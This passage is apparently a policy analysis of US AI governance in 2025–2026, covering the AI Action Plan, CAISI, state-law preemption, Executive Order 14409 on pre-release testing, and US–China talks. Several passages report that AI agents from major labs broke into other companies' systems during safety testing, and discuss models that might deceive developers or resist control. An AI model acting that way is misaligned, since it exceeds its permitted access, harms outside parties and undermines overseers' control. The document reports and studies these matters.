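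### What DeepSeek did to the argument

In late January 2025 an app from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded in Apple's store. DeepSeek said it had trained the model behind it, R1, for less than $6 million, a figure that left out earlier research. On 27 January, American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. Trump called this "a wake-up call for our industries" (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). But when a reporter asked whether DeepSeek was a threat to national security, he said no and called cheaper AI "a very good development" (Internet Governance Project, 2025).

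David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and added "Obviously not", according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*.

Sacks was wrong about China. As Meyer pointed out, it had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. DeepSeek had built a competitive model in a country with binding rules. DeepSeek's model also can't have been the reason for the repeal, because Trump had revoked the order a week before the market fell.

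In an interview for Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*, Sacks estimated that the best American models were three to six months ahead of Chinese ones. Two weeks earlier, a Biden White House official had cited estimates of six to 18 months. If Sacks was right, six months spent testing a finished model would eliminate the entire American lead. He blamed American companies for becoming complacent and wasting time on diversity programmes.

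A lead that short is a serious argument against slowing down alone, and people who want a lead for safety's sake would accept much of it. But it was a weak argument for repealing Biden's order, which had not made anyone wait. The same facts could also support stricter export controls. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that DeepSeek's success gave "ammunition" to officials who wanted such controls to keep American technology from China.

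### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that national security had too long been a pretext for "censorship and regulations". He also said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", though the institute's standards had always been voluntary.

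| | AI Safety Institute under Biden | CAISI from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to American models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Risks to test for | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, models acting maliciously on their own | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | Published tests covered American models | Compare them with American ones and look for hidden back doors and foreign influence |
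| Work abroad | Joint tests with the British institute | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology |

CAISI stayed within NIST, and Lutnick announced no change in its staff or budget. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that CAISI would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety.

In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw the new name as marking a shift from reducing long-term risks to pursuing speed and competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the institute's core mission continuing under another name.

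MacKenzie was right about most of the daily work, but the word "demonstrable" supports Carvao. Testers can show today that a model helps someone break into a network, but they can't easily show that a future model will escape its developers' control. A centre that waits for a demonstration may start work on that danger late. The list of risks was open-ended, so CAISI could still have studied loss of control if its leaders had wanted to.

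### The three pillars of the Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. Sacks signed it with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, who was secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan divides its recommendations into three "pillars".

1. *Innovation.* Agencies would look for regulations that "unnecessarily hinder" AI and revise or repeal them. Officials would review every investigation that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, had begun under Biden, to make sure that none of them unduly burdened AI. The plan also called for a "try-first" culture in industries that were slow to use AI, such as healthcare. Federal agencies would buy language models only from developers who kept them objective and free of ideological bias.

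2. *Infrastructure.* The government would speed up environmental permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants, offer federal land to build them on, strengthen the electricity grid and train more electricians and other workers. The authors' slogan was "Build, Baby, Build!"

3. *Diplomacy and security.* The United States would sell its allies complete packages of American chips, models and software. It would oppose Chinese influence in international bodies and tighten the enforcement of chip controls. This pillar also contained the plans for testing frontier models and preventing biological attacks.

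### Dominance as security

In a quotation at the front of the plan, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarised the plan as treating AI dominance as a foundation of national security. The reasoning was roughly that whoever had the largest AI industry and the most users would set the world's technical standards and gain the most economic and military strength. If America did not supply its allies with AI, they would buy from its rivals and come to depend on them. Selling more American AI, and building it faster, would therefore make the country safer. Rubio said in a statement released by the White House (2025) that winning the race was "non-negotiable".

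This argument about China's power is reasonable, because a country whose hospitals and army run on a rival's software is vulnerable. But it doesn't cover accidents with American models, which could become more likely as companies hurry. The AI Action Plan also compared AI to the space race, which had a clear endpoint in the Moon landing. The plan's goal was to reach dominance and then keep it, so the AI race would never end, and it didn't specify how large a lead would allow the country to slow down.

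The AI Action Plan connected the lead in models with safety in one passage. It said that because America was ahead, the risks in its frontier models were "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". If CAISI found that a new American model could break into the software that runs water plants, for example, the government could use the lead to get the flaws repaired before a Chinese developer caught up, without delaying the American model.

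The preview lasts only as long as the lead, which Sacks had put at three to six months. It also fails when the American model is available to everyone. The AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, but left each developer to decide whether to publish. The AI Action Plan argued that such models help start-ups, researchers and companies that can't send private data to an outside supplier, and could become a world standard. These benefits are real, but if an American company publishes the weights of its best model, a foreign adversary has the same abilities that day and can strip out the safeguards.

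### What the plan kept for safety

The authors wrote that the inner workings of frontier AI were "poorly understood" and that developers often could not explain why a model gave a particular answer. They concluded that this made AI hard to use where lives were at stake. Their main proposals on safety were these:

| Subject | Task | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Start a research programme | The Defense Department's research agency DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation |
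| Frontier models | Test them, with their developers, for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons | CAISI, with other agencies |
| Foreign models | Look for back doors and other malicious behaviour | CAISI, with security agencies |
| Biosecurity | Make federally funded research institutions use DNA suppliers that screen orders and customers | No agency named |
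| Biosecurity | Help suppliers share data about suspicious customers | White House science office |
| Incident response | Prepare standards and response teams for failures of AI systems | NIST, including CAISI |
| Threats to AI systems | Set up a centre for sharing information | Department of Homeland Security |

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. Control research looks for ways to keep a model from doing harm even if it tries to, and robustness means a model keeps working properly when somebody tries to trick it. All three are relevant to the worry that AI systems may escape human control. The AI Action Plan supported the research mainly so that the armed forces could use AI more fully. The 2021 commission and Sullivan had argued for testing on the same grounds. The purpose matters less here, because a method for seeing what a model is planning would be useful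 to anyone.

The biosecurity requirement was the strictest of these measures. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous germs and checks who the customer is. Someone who gets instructions from an AI model would still need the material, so screening can stop an attack even after a model's safeguards have failed. The AI Action Plan called for the government to enforce the rule rather than rely on institutions' assurances. A buyer without federal research money could still go to a supplier that does not screen.

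The incident measures would limit the damage after something went wrong. One would require government cybersecurity chiefs to consult their agencies' AI officers during an incident.

### Money and results

The plan specified no funding or deadlines for any of these tasks. Biden's 2024 memorandum had also provided no new money, but it had set deadlines for agencies. CAISI had a role in more than a dozen of the plan's proposals, a lot for an office that had started so small.

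The AI Action Plan set no budgets or deadlines, so it is hard to judge whether an agency fell behind. The clearest results by late 2026 were in testing. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were far more likely than American ones to comply with malicious requests, and in 2026 it made new testing agreements with AI companies.

The Defense Department largely departed from the AI Action Plan. The plan had called for the department to adopt AI aggressively while keeping it "secure and reliable", and to keep refining its guidelines for responsible AI. Six months later, Hegseth's strategy treated testing as an obstacle to speed.

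Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that many of the plan's provisions were part of an emerging bipartisan consensus, and that several would increase oversight and reduce risk. The group described investment in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan, which gives too much weight to one of about thirty items. But the group was right that the plan's contents were more careful than the slogans. Someone who had heard only Vance's speech would not have expected the plan to include a federal programme on controlling AI systems.

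Insurance Journal's *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025) criticised a gap in the plan. The plan acknowledged that today's models were hard to understand but did not discuss how much harder it would be to understand systems at least as capable as people. It promised to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks" but did not say what the government would do if it found one in an American model.

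### The campaign against state AI laws

With no federal law on frontier AI, state legislatures had begun to write their own rules. Nearly 40 states adopted AI measures in 2025, according to Stateline's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025). Republicans in Congress tried to pass a provision in Trump's main budget bill that would have blocked such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove it after opposition from both parties.

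The Action Plan, published later that month, took a milder approach. It said that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome" rules, but that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws". Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers looked for another way to block state laws in November. Congress declined to put a moratorium in the annual defence bill, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

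Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It put pressure on states in several ways:

- *Lawsuits.* The Justice Department would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- *A list.* The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws, including those that make models alter truthful answers or that may force companies to disclose information unconstitutionally.
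- *Money.* States on the list would lose some federal broadband funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies would consider giving grants only to states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them.
- *Federal rules.* The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national standard for what AI developers must report, which would override conflicting state laws. The FTC would explain when federal law against deception overrides state rules about a model's answers.
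- *Legislation.* Trump's advisers would draft a national law for Congress. It would leave alone state laws on child safety, on data centres and on states' own use of AI.

If a state required developers to publish their safety test results, the Commerce Department could put that law on its list as forced speech, and the state might lose broadband money. The Justice Department could sue the state. An agency could offer the state a grant on the condition that it stop enforcing the law, and the FCC could adopt a weaker reporting rule in the law's place. The order did not name laws against catastrophic risks among its exemptions, but it left room to add more.

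None of this cancelled a state law by itself, as the law firm Baker Botts explained. Only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress has given it, can make federal rules that override a state's. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) attacked news outlets for reporting that Trump had blocked the laws. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) expected a limited effect in the short and medium term, and told companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws.

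### What the order achieved

The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026, in a memo to staff titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The first big case concerned Colorado's AI law, the only one Trump had named in his order. The law would have required developers and users of AI to guard against "algorithmic discrimination", or unfair treatment of protected groups by automated systems. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

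According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee by making companies discriminate by race, sex and religion. The department needed a legal argument like this because a judge can't strike down a state law for weakening America's position against China.

On 27 April a federal judge barred Colorado from punishing violations of its AI law committed up to 14 days after his decision on xAI's request to suspend it, according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026). This was a success for the administration, since the law was due to take effect on 30 June, but the judge had not yet ruled on whether it was constitutional. The case was also about discrimination and had little to do with the dangers of frontier models.

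Six months after the order, states were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The privacy group EPIC contested every federal move against state laws, arguing that no president or agency could erase those laws, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in November. The administration sent Congress a legislative framework in March 2026, but in early December a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and EPIC's Alan Butler were still debating whether the federal government should override state laws, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

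### One rulebook, or none

Trump's case for overriding state AI laws was partly practical. A company that offers one model nationwide might have to satisfy 50 sets of rules, and a start-up can't pay as many lawyers as Google can. A strict state can also end up setting policy for people in other states, who have no vote there. In January 2026, Sacks told an audience that with 1,200 state AI laws "clamping down on innovation", America could lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026).

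Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* called a uniform federal framework a sensible goal, but objected that Trump was threatening state laws before Congress had put anything in their place. It argued that those laws were the only enforceable protection against discrimination, deception and catastrophic misuse.

A single federal law would solve the problem of too many conflicting state rules whether it was strict or lenient. Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard, and to justify it he relied on the race with China and the belief that rules slow companies down enough to affect who wins. He gave no estimate of how long any state law had delayed an American developer.

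### The five questions

Neither the orders nor the Action Plan asked a developer to delay training or releasing a model.

They also created no safety duty for AI companies. The AGORA law tracker's entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) notes that the plan applies mainly to the government. The DNA rule would bind research institutions, and the demand for unbiased models would bind companies that sell to federal agencies. A national reporting standard from the FCC could create a real duty for developers, but Trump asked the agency only to consider one.

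The plan supported research on AI control but left open how much the government would spend on it. This research addressed the fear of losing control of AI more directly than most of what Biden's institute had published.

The administration did not propose mutual restraint to China in these documents. Its diplomats were to use American influence in international bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence".

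Officials used the American lead in AI as a reason to remove rules, however large they thought it was. In January 2025 Sacks thought American models were only three to six months ahead, and said this proved the repeal right. By December Trump was more confident. "We are beating ALL COUNTRIES at this point in the race," he wrote in a post that LexisNexis (2025) quoted, but he warned that 50 sets of state rules would soon end the lead. In July 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat leading American systems on several tests, and Sacks again argued for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Someone who thinks AI rules do more harm than good could consistently hold all three positions. But if officials reasoned that way, the size of the lead didn't affect their conclusion, and a longer lead would not have made them more cautious.

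## The 2026 order on testing models before release

A little over a year after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, a new model led some of his officials to believe that the government should examine frontier models before public release. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

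Within a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Mythos found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance. A criminal with a similar model could find them too and would have no reason to report them.

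Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair as many flaws as possible before such abilities spread. Anthropic clearly used its lead over competitors to be careful, though about misuse rather than loss of control. It also called the new abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

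### New testing agreements

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

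Developers often reduced or removed the safeguards in the model versions they gave CAISI, so that the tests would show what a model could do and not just how well it refused dangerous requests.

These agreements were voluntary. The day before CAISI announced them, The New York Times reported that Mythos had led the administration to consider ordering a mandatory review of models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Two weeks later, officials showed companies a draft order under which the review would be voluntary.

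### The signing that Trump called off

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, reconstructed much of what happened next:

1. In the days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement urged him to make testing mandatory.
2. On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon.
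3. Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, Trump spoke with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). An official said Sacks had called without anybody else knowing and "derailed" the order.
4. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already flying to Washington, the White House called it off.
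5. Trump told reporters that he had disliked parts of the text. He said that the United States was "leading everybody" and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

People close to the events disagreed about why the signing was postponed. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported another explanation, that several chief executives could not attend. PYMNTS reported that Musk publicly denied pressing the administration to shelve the order.

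The industry was divided as well. OpenAI supported the order, Semafor reported, while opponents found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. Treasury Secretary Bessent reportedly wanted Trump to sign, even though he thought America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead.

Trump said the country was ahead of everybody and gave that as the reason not to risk even a short, voluntary wait. This is almost the opposite of the argument that a lead gives a country time to work on safety.

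### Would a voluntary review stay voluntary?

Sacks reportedly passed on a worry from some in the industry that voluntary review could become licensing. This could happen without any change in the law. Once most developers submit their models, officials and customers may treat an unreviewed model as unsafe, and a company that depends on government contracts may feel unable to refuse review. Opponents feared that developers would then have to wait for permission while Chinese companies released their models.

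The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in early May that a review every model must pass would become "a tool of political power" for later administrations. It preferred that companies voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. The order Trump eventually signed is close to this proposal, but it gives the main role to an intelligence agency.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors, replied that the draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and that most of it was about defending the government's own computers. They admitted that a 90-day wait would be a real drawback, that CAISI might lack the staff to test every model, and that officials could favour some companies when choosing who got early access. But they argued that without an order, officials would still get access to models through private deals with no stable rules. They added that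 after a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, a government with no procedure would probably write worse rules in a panic.

Just Security added that the order invoked no law that would let Trump require licences. Opponents also assumed that China imposes no comparable burden on its own developers. The China scholar Matt Sheehan disputed this, pointing to Chinese rules.

The supporters had the better argument about the text. But the opponents worried about what officials would do once companies were used to being reviewed, and a disclaimer gives only limited protection against that.

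### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after he called off the ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable changes from the May draft. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. Trump also added the commerce secretary to the officials the agencies in charge had to consult.

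| | Biden's 2023 order | May 2026 draft | Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Generally those above 10^26 training operations | Those above a classified threshold | Those above a classified threshold for cyber abilities |
| What developers had to do | Report training plans and test results | Nothing, but they could offer access | Nothing, but they can offer access |
| Government access before wider release | No period set | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |

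*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) opens by crediting American AI leadership to the country's talent and to the refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Section 3 contains the testing provisions.

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' skill at cyberattack and defence, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Secrecy stops developers from training models to look harmless on the tests, and stops hackers from learning which abilities worry the government most. But it also means a company can't work out from public information whether a model will reach the threshold. It could do so if the threshold were based on training compute, which companies can calculate in advance.

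The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, after consulting other officials. The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own. The order does not name CAISI, the developers' main contact for testing, but it gives a consulting role to CAISI's parent body, NIST.

A developer may ask whether the order covers its model. If it does, the developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these organisations together, partly to protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

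The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. If a developer gave the government a model on 1 September, trusted partners could receive it on 1 October and might spend six weeks using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The public would then get the model in mid-November, ten or eleven weeks after the review began. The order does not limit how long the partners may have the model before the public does.

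Under the last clause of Section 3, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only that section, so it did not stop officials from using other powers over AI models.

The rest of the order deals mainly with cyber defence. It covers better protection for federal networks, help for rural hospitals and community banks, and a Treasury-led clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. It also directs prosecutors to prioritise crimes in which people use AI to break into computers.

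Together, these provisions made Anthropic's handling of Mythos government policy. Defenders get the most capable model first, so they can repair their systems before attackers get anything as good. A lead over China gives defenders more time to do this, as the Action Plan had suggested. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country the global leader in AI.

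### Two releases that changed in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its AI models Mythos 5 or Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

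Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said officials had given it no detailed written support for their position. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the directive as the first known use of export controls in this way. Commerce Secretary Lutnick lifted the ban about three weeks later, after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

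The government never published the directive, and its legal basis was doubtful. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unlikely that the department could have relied on a control that covered model weights, because that control came from the Diffusion Rule, which Trump's officials had already abandoned.

On 26 June, OpenAI offered its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch that day. By 8 July, the administration had approved a broad release. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI's consent was voluntary only in name, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

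The think tank has a point, since a request from officials who have just shut down a competitor's product is hard to refuse. But neither episode shows the voluntary framework becoming a licensing system, because the framework did not exist yet. Officials used an older power against one company and made an informal request to the other. They might have done the same if Trump had never signed the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned about this kind of improvised intervention.

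Critics also said the interventions would help China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that they could slow American innovation and give Chinese developers an advantage in foreign markets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote that customers would turn to Chinese models if Washington could cut off American ones without warning. In *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*, Gioino (2026) reported that Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, agreed that the unpredictability was harmful but thought price mattered more. Published rules would address much of the senators' complaint without weakening the tests.

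### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline for the voluntary framework, but it would not disclose the contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official who said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Staff from several companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, met officials the next day to go through the document.

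Most of what outsiders know comes from people who briefed reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either of these.
- It excludes open-weight models.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security storage, with limits on who can use them and detailed logs of access.
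- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

The meeting also left companies with advice to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release.

The framework excludes open models, which is a serious gap. A company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A review before release is therefore most valuable for open models. The framework also can't do much about Chinese models, because it depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", as a source told Axios.

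Officials had some reason to keep parts of the process secret, including the benchmark and the security arrangements for unreleased models. There seems to be much less reason to keep developers from knowing how to ask for a review. Smaller AI companies complained that secrecy favoured the large ones, Nolan (2026) reported in August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from the left and right called for publication.

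The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the useful content blacked out, but the pages showed that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had taken part. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

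Officials told CAISI to pause its reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story with unnamed sources that was cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The public thereby lost another source of information, since the institute's reports under Biden had at least let outsiders see how the tests worked and where they fell short.

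### Cyberattacks and loss of control

The order's benchmark measures only skill at cyber operations. The order would not cover a model that deceived its developers or resisted their control unless the model was also good enough at hacking. Hacking skill makes a model more dangerous whether or not a person is directing it, but testing whether a model can attack a network on instruction does not show whether it would attack one uninstructed.

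A government review in the last weeks before release may also come too late to prevent accidents that happen while a developer is still testing a model. Nolan reported that by early August, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a second report under that title, found in September that the final framework had no process for publicly reporting such incidents.

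The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a shift from AI safety under Biden's order to security against outside threats. In a separate memorandum of 5 June, Trump did tell national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "steerable, and controllable". The memorandum is more careful than Hegseth's January strategy, but it applies to the government's own systems and does not limit what developers can train.

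### Applying the five questions

The June interventions kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for about three weeks and delayed the wider launch of GPT-5.6 by about 12 days. Officials who had promised to remove barriers were holding back the country's best models because they feared what people might do with them. The order itself allows a delay of 30 days or more, but only if the company agrees.

Order 14409 does not bind developers, and neither does the accord that six companies signed in September. The export control directive was compulsory, but it applied to one company and officials could lift it whenever they chose. Other developers could not learn from it what standard they had to meet.

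The order provides no new money. It directs officials to look for existing grants that could support AI tools for finding software flaws. Such funding is useful for defence but does little for research on controlling AI. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

The order also makes no offer of mutual restraint to China, which it does not mention by name.

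Trump cited America's lead in AI as a reason to refuse a review in May, then accepted most of the same text in June. The lead can hardly have changed much in those twelve days. The shorter review may have satisfied him, or Bessent's side may have won the argument inside the White House. Trump never said how far ahead the country would have to be before he would accept a 90-day review.

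## Calls to slow down, talks with China and the company accord

Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in mid-May 2026. In a CNBC interview on 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted that they would be having them if China were that far ahead. A week later, Trump called off the signing of his testing order because the United States was "leading everybody".

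Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent also called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said he wanted the most innovation along with the highest level of safety. The two delegations planned a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors", such as criminals and terrorists. On 19 May Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. The summit did not resolve the dispute over Nvidia's H200 chips.

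### Why China wanted to talk

DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists, gives some support to Bessent's explanation. In it, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society wrote that Chinese officials had at first treated Anthropic's Mythos model as American hype or as a pretext for denying China access. She wrote that they then began to worry that American companies would build powerful cyberattack tools, keep China from using them, and leave Chinese telephone networks and other infrastructure exposed.

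China had grounds for this worry, which depends on an American lead. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to Mythos had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July. None of the organisations was Chinese, and Amodei had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

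But the lead explains only why China wanted to talk. American officials were afraid of criminals getting such models, and they would have been at least as afraid if a Chinese company had built the first one. Neither side had to give up much for the agreement either, since both governments already wanted to keep dangerous models away from criminals. If the lead gave Trump bargaining power in Beijing, he doesn't seem to have used it to ask for limits on what China could train.

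### Sharing methods or trading limits

Experts disagreed about how much to seek from the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wanted agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser degree, American capabilities. He also wanted tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and saw no conflict between the agreements and the controls. The industry analyst Paul Triolo hoped for a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines on issues such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and the theft of models.

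MacCarthy and Schonander thought both ideas too ambitious. They proposed that technical experts from the two governments meet regularly to share their methods for testing models and reducing risks. Neither government's precautions would depend on what the other did. Their example was the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Each government already favoured human control for its own reasons, so they only had to negotiate when and how to say so.

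They also warned about whom to send to talks with China. At the Geneva talks in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

This plan is realistic about how little the two governments trust each other, and better tests would help both of them. But it leaves out the problem that most needs a deal, which is how to slow development. A government may adopt a better test for its own sake, but it will be much less willing to slow down its own developers, because a rival that keeps going would gain an advantage. Only a mutual promise, with some way of checking it, could remove that advantage, and MacCarthy and Schonander would put off such promises until the two sides trusted each other more.

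### The calls to slow down

In August more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to slow AI development deliberately. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that critics accused the signatories of being naive about China, of seeking rules that would protect their own companies, and of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The last criticism is only partly fair, because a company that stops alone loses ground to domestic competitors. But the companies could at least have tried to agree among themselves.

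The argument intensified sharply in September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that executives who sounded calm in the press expressed fear in private. People already had reason to listen, because OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

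Four days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that spending more on preventing risks was no longer enough, and that developers had to improve their models more slowly and "make wise use of the time we gain". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed that the pace should slow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) described Altman as supporting a voluntary slowdown.

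In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington to slow China down. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he wanted the government to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking machines to China, and to act against smuggling and the renting of chips in other countries. He also wanted a crackdown on Chinese developers that copied American models. These measures fit with the rest of his plan because, as he had argued in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a shortage of chips in China would let Americans slow down without giving up their position.

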